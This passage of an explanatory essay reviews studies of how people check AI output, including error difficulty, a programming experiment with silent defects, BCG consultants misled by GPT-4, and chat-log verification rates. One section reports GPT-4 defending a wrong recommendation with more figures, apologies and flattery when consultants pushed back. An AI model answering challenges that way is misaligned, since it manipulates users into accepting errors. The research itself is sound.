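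Popowski and colleagues warn that predicting a system's errors may require more knowledge than predicting its ordinary behaviour, because people often need to know how the system works inside to see where it will fail. For example, a user may correctly predict that a chatbot will produce a tidy list of references without knowing whether the references exist.

Checking is less worthwhile when users can't tell where the errors are. In the memo, the two best checks would find an average of 0.125 errors each, while two chosen at random would find an average of 0.0775 each. If a check had to find at least 0.1 errors to be worth the time, making two checks would be worthwhile only for a worker who knew where to look.

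### Rejecting answers that are right

Checking more does harm if it leads people to reject good answers. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it does better than the alternative. In one experiment, participants used application details to predict how well business students would do, then chose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

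It is reasonable to trust an algorithm less after an error, but not to switch to a forecaster that makes larger errors. Participants seem to have forgiven human mistakes more easily than the algorithm's. This is consistent with Logg, Minson and Moore's finding that people often give more weight to algorithms than to people, because their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during their main trials partly because people react strongly to an algorithm's errors.

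Recent evidence suggests that people sometimes reject better answers from AI. When Steyvers and colleagues' participants disagreed with the model on multiple-choice questions, the model was right slightly more often than they were. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the general bonus cut outright acceptance from 73% to 30% on images that the AI identified better than people. The researchers call this underreliance. Yet accuracy on those images rose from 81% to 84%, probably because some participants chose to work alone, which didn't count as outright acceptance, and then gave the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus.

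Checking a right answer can also waste time. Some of Yazan and colleagues' participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. But the researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results, so web search is probably more useful for most questions.

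### Do people judge the savings correctly?

The view assumes that people know roughly how much time and effort they save. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The tasks took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you note.

In the first study, people could use a chatbot for any task, and they used it for 47% of them. A separate group who only read the tasks said they would prefer to use AI for 33%. For the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the second group stated a preference and had no chatbot on the page, so part of the gap may come from convenience.

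The second study compared the time and effort people expected AI to save with what it actually saved. One group estimated how much time and effort the tasks would take, while the researchers randomly assigned another group to do them with or without AI.

| | Expected saving from AI | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Mental effort (seven-point scale) | 0.90 | 0.62 |

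The time saved was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier versions AI made people about ten seconds slower. People correctly estimated how long they would take alone, but thought using AI would take half as long as it did. Much of the time went on writing the request. AI did reduce effort, though by less than people expected, so someone who used it to make a task feel easier was partly right.

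In the third study, people who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Using AI did not correct their beliefs about its speed, at least within one session.

These results weaken the claim that users weigh benefits and drawbacks accurately, but they concern using AI, not checking it. Participants also overestimated how much effort the tasks would take without AI. If people similarly overestimate the effort of checking, they will skip some worthwhile checks, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

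### Rare errors are harder to spot

Even people who do check may miss a larger share of errors as AI improves and errors become rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms where half showed cancer, but 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

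When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. The same may happen to someone checking a summary after reading fifty accurate ones. This effect probably matters less when a check has a clear result, such as finding that a cited report doesn't exist.

This partly supports the case for checking little, since a check is worth less if it often misses rare errors. But this also makes missed errors more likely. If errors in Lijo's example took ten minutes to find instead of five once they became rare, checking would stop being worthwhile once the error rate fell to about 1.7%. An AI that made errors in 2% of drafts would then leave about twice as many errors in the finished work as one that made errors in 20%, even if the worker checked for exactly as long as was worthwhile.

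### Whose time, and which part

A choice that is reasonable for the user may be bad for someone else. In an example from Huang and colleagues, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% weight. Suppose a check takes the worker one unit of effort and raises the chance of success by five percentage points. The worker gains only 0.7 units from the check, less than the effort it takes, and so skips it. The employer would want it done, because they gain 1.3 units and count the effort as only 0.3. Similarly, lawyers who submit invented cases leave judges and opponents to find the errors.

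The time and effort of checking also can't explain why someone checks the part less likely to contain an error when both parts take equally long to check and an error in either would do equal harm. The office worker checked the totals, which had a 1% chance of error, and skipped the references, which had a 15% chance. A shortage of time explains why the worker made only two checks, but not why one of them was on the totals. The worker chose sensibly given what they believed, but the belief was false and led them to miss the error.

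Yazan and colleagues' experiment comes close to this situation, because the search button was equally easy to reach for every question. Differences in the effort of starting a search therefore can't explain which answers people checked. Whether they checked depended more on their existing perceptions, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on features of the answer. This doesn't show that they checked the wrong answers, since they had little way of knowing which ones were wrong.

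## Whether users check the wrong things or fail to recognise errors they examine

More accurate beliefs about AI mainly help users catch errors they would otherwise never examine, so the value of those beliefs depends on how many missed errors go unexamined and how many are examined but not recognised. The views differ on which is more common. If people judge AI as they would judge a person, they would miss errors in the parts that look easy because they don't check them, whereas if polished writing misleads them, they would often read an error and accept it.

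### Errors at every level of difficulty

If AI failed only on questions that people find hard, users could accept its answers to easy questions and check only the hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were base models, and developers had trained the others further to follow instructions.

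| Task | Examples | What made an item harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters | More letters |
| Geography | The largest city within 98 km of Altea | A less well-known place |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgements of difficulty |
| Transforming information | Rescheduling an agenda, listing a patient's drugs alphabetically | Longer text and more changes to it |

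The researchers gave every item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people who would fail it, based on human estimates. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92. Each model received every item in 15 wordings. A program sorted the 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

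Models generally got fewer items right as difficulty for humans rose, so that difficulty predicted errors on average. But models also made errors on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% of them right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which an AI's errors fall on the items people find difficult. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. This is a stricter standard than correlation. Suppose two models are tested on items spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, and each gets 60% right. One gets 100% right at the three easiest levels and nothing right at the two hardest. The other gets 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, from easiest to hardest.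 Both do worse on harder items, but only users of the first model can safely skip checking the easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each model's results resembled such a step. If success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, their measure x is the curve's steepest slope, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

difficulty concordance = 100 × x / (x + 1)

Models trained to follow instructions got more answers right than base models, but their correct answers had lower concordance.

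Newer models also gave fewer avoidant answers. Early models often gave responses that no user could mistake for an answer. In GPT-4 these had almost disappeared, and wrong answers had replaced many of them. Models also did not consistently avoid more questions as difficulty rose, so a user couldn't take a confident reply to a hard question as a sign that the model could answer it correctly.

The wording of a question affected the newer models less, but some wordings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones. A user who adopts a wording because it worked on a hard question could therefore get worse answers to easy ones.

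### Accepting wrong answers to hard questions

In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or whether they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. The first human study had shown that people can tell which questions are hard. People seem not to have used that knowledge to decide how suspicious to be, although some may have assumed that a question hard for people would be easy for a computer.

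Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams came close to a safe region, where the models seldom made errors and people usually noticed them. Anagrams are much easier to verify than to solve. People expected about 97% of others to fail to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can confirm in under a minute that "acknowledgements" uses the same letters. Someone without a map and population figures has no similar way to check an answer about the largest city near Toronto.

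These participants were looking directly at the wrong answers, so they didn't miss the errors because they were looking at the wrong part of the page. But people can look at an answer without working it out. Someone who glances at a 20-digit total and accepts it has seen every digit but hasn't checked the sum. When the evidence of an error lies outside the answer, reading the answer carefully may not help a user catch it any more than skipping the answer would.

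None of the 32 models used external tools or the long written reasoning of later models, so their error rates are out of date. Judging an answer without outside evidence is probably still difficult, because the difficulty depends more on the question and the reader than on the model.

### Why school mathematics gave a different result

Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT 3.5 failed school mathematics problems about equally often however hard people found them. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results. Sums of one to a hundred digits vary much more in difficulty than the problems on a school test, and a relationship is easier to detect over a wide range. The school result also comes from a single model that could solve most of the problems, while many of Zhou and colleagues' models were much weaker.

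The two studies also measured difficulty differently. Zhou and colleagues used features such as the amount of carrying in a sum. More carrying gives both a person and a model working without tools more chances to make a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux used the share of people who got each problem wrong. Adults may fail a school problem because they have forgotten a rule, and such failures are a poor guide to how a model trained on many textbooks will do.

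*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) shows that how hard people find a task can be a good guide to how hard AI finds it within one kind of task, but a bad guide across different kinds. The study compared how long people took to solve puzzles with how much reasoning text AI models produced. Within each family of puzzles, the ones that took people longer also tended to take models more text, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all the puzzles, the correlation was negative. Arithmetic puzzles took people the most time, but every model produced the least text on them. Models produced the most text on mazes, which took people less time than average.

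These are measures of effort, not errors. If errors follow the same pattern, the office worker could reasonably use how hard a topic is for people to decide which reference to check first, since a report on an obscure point is probably riskier than a famous one. Using that difficulty to choose between checking the references and checking the totals would be a mistake.

### Uneven ability in reasoning models

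How hard people find a problem seems to predict models' errors less well as models get better at reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested models on competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for people was known. With more reasoning, the models solved more of the problems that people find hard, and human difficulty no longer predicted which ones they would fail. The models still wrote longer workings for problems that people find hard. When a chatbot "thinks" for a long time, that is therefore a better sign that people would find the problem hard than that the answer is wrong.

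Leading models in mid-2026 also failed at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which was strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Models released since then may do better.

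Even a belief about how well AI answers one narrow kind of question can be too broad. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 commonsense questions. Every model got the same ten questions right every time and the same three wrong every time. Some categories contained questions of both sorts, although five questions per category are too few to show how common this is. The questions were meant to be easy for people, but the researchers did not test them on people.

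Choosing a bigger model or asking for more reasoning doesn't reliably remove the problem. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites studies in which larger models did worse on certain tests, and others in which accuracy fell when models reasoned for longer.

The length of a task is still a useful guide in programming. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model completed half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, the chance of success would be:

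chance of success = 0.5^(hours / 16)

The model would then complete about 84% of four-hour tasks and 96% of one-hour tasks. The researchers' estimates for leading models suggest that the risk of failure is higher at the start of a task and falls later, so a model with the same 16-hour result would fail short tasks somewhat more often than this. A programmer would be right to check long tasks more closely, but would still miss errors by assuming that short ones are safe.

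### Programmers who ran the wrong tests

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 programming experiment, provides the fullest record of how people's checks fail. Each of its 36 participants was asked to produce six short Python programs with an AI agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two had defects that caused a visible failure, and two had silent defects. The programs with silent defects passed a set of automatic checks, but participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

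In a billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The researchers traced what participants did in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
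|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most failures to fix the defect came from checks that could not have revealed it. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 tasks. In 34 of these, they never produced evidence that could have revealed it, although in 28 of the 34 they had done more than the experiment required. Five failures were counted as failures to recognise the defect, but the true number may be higher, since some participants may have read the faulty line of code without noticing the problem.

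Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had fixed a defect. They fixed the billing defect in 75% of cases but caught only 8% of the defects in a scheduling task, where the program merged classes that ran back to back. Yet their average confidence was 4.5 out of 5 for billing and 4.1 for scheduling, and it ranged from 3.8 to 4.5 across all six tasks. When participants failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 about four times in five.

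Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that slower checking works better, because fixing a defect also takes time.

Programming skill seems to have helped more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense, because someone has to understand the task to think of testing it with a charge and an equal refund.

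After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed, and then completed three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum, having done so in over 90% of tasks both times, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their tests also appeared better targeted, though that change could be due to chance. Practice with this kind of task could explain the improvement just as well as a new suspicion of the agent could.

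A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so the proportions may differ in real software work. A programmer who knows a large project well might think of better tests, or might have far more code to check.

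### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Experienced professionals can also do worse with AI on a task they usually get right. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary of what AI can do, since AI helps with one task but harms work on another that seems about as hard.

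About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing a new shoe and writing a press release for it. With GPT-4, they completed about 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated over 30% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer without careful guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed to answer the question, but details in interview notes changed the conclusion. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in using it.

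| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training did not protect consultants from the error and may have made it more likely, though the evidence that the two AI groups differed is weak. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the recommendations for coherence. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those with AI scored higher than those without. A manager reading a wrong recommendation would therefore have had less reason to suspect an error if the consultant had used AI.

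Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to over-reliance. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interview notes, and consultants followed its conclusion. The shorter times suggest that some consultants read the notes less closely, but the published results can't show which consultants skipped the notes and which read them and still accepted GPT-4's conclusion.

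A follow-up looked at 72 consultants who did question GPT-4's answers to the brand case. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants pushed back, GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation with more figures. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort without changing the conclusion. These consultants checked the answers by asking the system that had made the error, although the interview notes would have been better evidence. To show that the replies caused consultants to give in, researchers would need to compare these consultants with others who checked outside the chat.

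The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4's arguments supported a reasonable opinion. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the answer the researchers considered correct, which suggests that the case pointed fairly clearly to one brand. His objection about the model's age is stronger, because current models may find the clue.

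The brand case was a single task, chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it. It shows that AI can lead skilled people away from an answer they would otherwise have found, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting.

### How much each failure contributes

The programming experiment allows a rough estimate of how much preventing each failure would help. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and fixed it in 26 of them. If they had also produced evidence in the other 34 tasks and fixed the defect at the same rate, they would have fixed about 25 more, raising their overall success rate from 39% to 75%. If they had instead recognised and fixed every defect they had evidence of, they would have fixed only nine more, raising it to 52%. The first estimate is probably too high, because the participants who thought of the right test were probably better programmers.

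Radiologists, by contrast, had looked at most of the nodules they missed. A nodule is visible on the X-ray, whereas a silent defect may show up only when someone runs the right test. AI outputs differ in the same way, so whether users mostly check the wrong things or fail to recognise errors they examine probably depends on the task.

| Output | What would reveal an error | How errors probably escape most often |
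|---|---|---|
| Reference to a report that doesn't exist | Searching for the report | The user doesn't search |
| Real reference that doesn't support the claim | Reading the source | The user doesn't open the source, or reads only enough to see that it exists |
| Total | Redoing the sum from the right figures | The user doesn't redo it |
| Contract summary | Comparing it with the contract | The user doesn't open the contract, or misses a changed or absent detail |
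| Computer program | A test of the particular fault | The user tests something else |
| Explanation of an unfamiliar subject | An independent source | The user reads the explanation but can't tell that it is wrong |
| Advice about a colleague | Often nothing available in advance | The user reads the advice but has no clear standard to judge it by |

The programming row is based on direct records of what people did. The evidence for references is less direct, though participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment inspected only about a tenth of the links they saw. For explanations, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The other rows are inferences from what checking would require.

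It is harder to say how often users notice an error and then defer to the AI. The consultants' conversations suggest that this happens, but to count such cases, researchers would have to record users' doubts before the final decision. The four programmers who recognised a defect without fixing it may have tried and failed, rather than deferred to the AI.

Beliefs about AI could therefore help users catch many of the errors in references and totals, where users mainly need a reason to make a simple check. They would help less with explanations and advice. In programming, a general belief that AI makes mistakes would have made little difference, since participants already did extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. A more specific belief, such as that AI agents mishandle refunds or events that share a boundary, could have helped them choose which test to run.

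## Whether beliefs about AI decide what gets checked, and whether experience corrects them

Knowing which parts of an AI's answer are likely to be wrong helps users only if they use that knowledge to decide what to check. They could learn where errors are likely from everyday use, but only if they find out when the AI was wrong. Most experiments on these questions record whether people let an AI answer for them, which is easier to measure than whether they check what it wrote.

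### One AI, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues tracked people's beliefs about a simulated AI assistant from one answer to the next. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel questions and 90% of picture questions. The 240 participants each faced ten questions of each kind, with the tasks in random order, making 7,200 decisions in total. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

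Participants' starting estimates barely depended on the task. After allowing for participants' beliefs at the end of the previous task, the estimates for grammar, travel and pictures differed by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The AI's actual accuracies differed by up to 60 points, but participants couldn't have known this because the researchers chose the accuracies. Still, participants seem to have started with one general opinion of the AI rather than a separate opinion for each task, even though many people would expect a chatbot to be good at grammar.

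The carry-over between tasks, of three to four points in every ten, may occur because experience of one task changes what people expect on the next, or because some people rate AI more highly on everything. The carry-over nearly disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, which favours the second explanation. However, this method tends to underestimate carry-over when each person changes task only twice.

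The random order allows a fairer test, because chance decided which accuracy a participant had just seen. Each extra ten points of accuracy on the previous task raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points. Someone who did travel planning right after the picture questions would therefore start only about five points higher than someone who did it right after grammar, where the AI was right a third as often. Starting estimates varied more with general attitudes, and were seven or eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation.

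### Learning at half speed

Participants learned slowly even though they saw the correct answer after every question. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. How far the rule says to move depends on how firmly a person holds the belief, so the researchers asked participants how they would revise their estimate if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Their replies can be converted into a number of imagined earlier answers, n. After the AI's first answer t is 1, after its second t is 2, and so on:

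change in estimate = (result − current estimate) / (n + t)

Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. A right answer counts as 100% and a wrong one as 0%, so if the first answer is wrong, the estimate should change by (0 − 70) / (9 + 1) = −7 points, to 63%. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required, which in this example would be a drop to about 66.5%.

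The difference grows over a whole task. If the AI gets three of ten grammar questions right, someone who follows Bayes' rule lowers their estimate of its accuracy to about 49%. Someone who adjusts half as much ends at about 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy.

Only 3,430 revisions passed the strictest quality checks, but looser rules that kept up to 6,560 gave nearly the same result. Careless replies to the hypothetical questions could make people seem to learn more slowly than they did. Slow learning can coexist with algorithm aversion, because a small loss of trust can be enough to change a close choice.

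### From beliefs to choices

Participants' beliefs about the AI affected whether they let it answer. Someone who would otherwise let the AI answer half the questions would let it answer about 59% if they thought it 20 points more accurate, and about 42% if they were 20 points more confident in themselves. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI's accuracy matter more than self-confidence, but the two effects are too similar in size for the data to show clearly which is larger.

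Even when people held the same belief about the AI's accuracy, the odds that they would let it answer were about three times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions. They may have felt more able to judge a sentence than to recall a fact about something in a photograph.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that beliefs influence reliance, but it did not measure checking. Participants decided whether to rely on the AI before they saw its answer, and then got the correct answer without any effort. Delegating a task also doesn't always show trust. Someone who can't read Finnish has good reason to let a chatbot translate a Finnish contract even if they distrust it, and has no easy way to check the translation. The researchers call for studies in which users have to decide whether and how to verify an answer.

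### How often users question an answer

Chat logs show some of the checking people do in ordinary use. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its own AI to look for signs of skilful use in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Some of these conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
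|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that Claude might be missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts or claims | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People making artifacts were less likely to question what they got, even though they were more likely to explain their goal (64% against 49%) and to specify a format. This fits the view that polished work discourages checking. The office worker's memo would count as an artifact. But people may also have run the program or shown the draft to a colleague, which the logs would not record. Accuracy may also matter less for some artifacts, such as the layout of a web page.

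Users who kept refining Claude's work questioned its reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who did not. Longer conversations give people more chances to question Claude's reasoning, so this difference doesn't show that refining an answer makes them more critical. The sample also left out very short exchanges, and Claude's users in the week sampled may have been more experienced than the public.

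Biswas and Lin looked at users' individual replies instead of whole conversations. They counted a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. When a chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users checked or challenged it in 28.7% of their next messages. In the rest, they carried on as if the answer were right, although some may have looked it up elsewhere first.

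Some conversations had many checks and challenges, and others had few. This difference explains most of why users who questioned one answer were much more likely to question the next, so catching one error may do little to make people more watchful in the messages that follow.

Asking the chatbot is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that may have made the error. Opening a source is usually better. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references. They interacted most with ChatGPT's, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%.

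The students were asked to judge each answer's accuracy, so people probably open even fewer references in everyday use. But some questions were about familiar subjects, such as why leaves change colour, and the students may have felt able to judge those answers themselves. They mostly rated their satisfaction above four out of five.

### Numbers, sources and advice

No study seems to have recorded how often the same people check a chatbot's numbers, sources and advice. A rough comparison of separate studies suggests that people don't check AI most often in the areas where they trust it least.

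University students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* trusted ChatGPT more for coding than for finding references. If distrust determined what people check, they should check references more than code. But readers in Ding and colleagues' experiment inspected only about a tenth of the links they saw, and Ouyang and Narechania's students opened few links, while the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did more than the required checks in 65 of 71 tasks.

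Habit may explain this better than trust. Programmers learn to test code no matter who wrote it, while few people learn to look up every reference in a document. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies involved different people and the programmers knew the researchers would assess their work. Clicking a link also differs from searching for a reference that has no link, which someone would have to do to discover an invented one.

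There is even less evidence about numbers and advice. The logs do not show whether a user doubts a total or a date, and a person who disagrees with a chatbot's advice can ignore it without saying so.

### What people say they check

People say they are more careful than they appear to be in the logs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verify chatbot answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some of those who said they always verify were thinking of academic or professional work. In Warren and colleagues' survey, nearly everyone said they verify only some answers.

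People say they verify everything, but fewer than one in ten Claude conversations include a fact check. These findings are hard to reconcile unless most checking happens outside the chat, as some of it does. People may also count comparing an answer with what they already know as verification, or may want to appear careful. Researchers would need to ask people what they check and then record what those same people do across all the programs they use.

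People can skip checking an AI's answer for reasons that have little to do with how reliable they think AI is. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reported not verifying an answer because the tool had summarised all the key information. This participant seems to have skipped the check because they thought there was nothing left to find out, although a complete summary can still be wrong.

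### Scores on law-school problems

If using AI were enough to teach people about its errors, they should have a fair idea of how well they did after solving twenty problems with its help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, using logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. In the first study, participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem and were not told whether their answers were right. In the second study, some participants worked without AI, and everyone was offered money for accurately estimating their own score.

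| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |

ChatGPT helped people solve more problems, but they overestimated how many they had solved by three or four. On average they scored slightly below ChatGPT working alone, which got 13.7, so their own reasoning did not make up for its errors.

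In the second study, AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so people overestimated about as much without AI as with it. This gives little support to the university announcement of the research, HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which suggests that AI causes the overestimate. People without AI were also no better at telling which of their answers were right. For a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, participants had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it.

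The first study also asked participants how many of the 20 problems they thought ChatGPT would solve without help. Their average estimate rose from 16.5 before they started to 17.7 after they had worked through the problems with it, even though it gets about a third of them wrong. A few impossible answers above 20 seem to have distorted both averages, but the estimates also rose in groups of participants without such answers. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the correct answers, and their beliefs did shift in the right direction.

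Most participants did little that could have revealed the errors. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described uses that the researchers classed as high trust, such as pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Another 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves.

### Knowing about AI

In both studies by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the HIIT announcement that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence.

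The link is weak, however. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20, so differences in technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in how far people misjudged their scores. Participants also rated their own understanding, and someone who tends to think well of themselves will probably overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test score. That alone could produce the correlations. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not measure AI literacy in the group without AI.

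It is safer to conclude that technical knowledge did not help. Participants who claimed more of it scored no higher, and in the second study they were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people with higher AI literacy started with slightly more optimistic estimates of the AI but were no more likely to let it answer. People need to understand a law-school problem to tell whether a language model got it wrong, and knowing how the model works doesn't give them that understanding. Similarly, *Looks Fine to Me* found that programming skill helped people fix silent defects, but experience with AI agents did not.

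Months of regular use may not help either. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, while participants became less confident that they could prove their answers to the harder problems. In the last survey, about 48% solved the hardest of four mathematics problems, but belief that the answer was right was about 35 points higher. Each survey included only 21 to 36 people, partly different each time, and there was no comparison group. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effects of using AI, but it does show that heavy users can be badly wrong about their own results.

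### Why missed errors teach nothing

Users learn from an error only if they discover it. Some errors are obvious, as when a program crashes or a recipe fails. But an invented reference goes unnoticed until someone looks for it, and a wrong notice period may go unnoticed until the contract ends. Experience therefore teaches people mostly about the errors that are easiest to notice. In the HIIT announcement, Daniela da Silva Fernandes says of current AI tools, "We are not learning about our mistakes."

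*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* draws on interviews with 36 graduate students to describe how people learn from AI failures they notice. When a failure alerts users to a risk, they take precautions, such as verifying that kind of answer or no longer using AI for that task, and accept the remaining risk until the next failure. This process can give users the task-specific beliefs they need to check AI well, but it starts only when they notice a failure.

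What users discover also depends on what they already check. In the invented memo example, the worker has time for two checks and uses them on the totals and the advice, the parts they trust least.

After enough memos, the worker learns from these checks that the totals are nearly always right. Once their estimate of the error rate for totals drops below the 3% they expect for the summary, they check the summary instead and find that it is wrong 10% of the time. Their estimate for the advice settles at its true rate of about 5%. They never check the references, 15% of which are wrong, because they still think the figure is only 2%.

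| | Parts the worker checks | Expected errors left per memo |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Totals and advice | 0.25 |
| After long experience | Summary and advice | 0.16 |
| With accurate beliefs | References and summary | 0.06 |

The worker's suspicion of the totals led them to check, and they learned it was needless when they found almost no errors. They trusted the references too much to check them, so experience did not correct that misplaced trust. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this problem in their 60-round delegation test by telling participants every time whether the answer was right.

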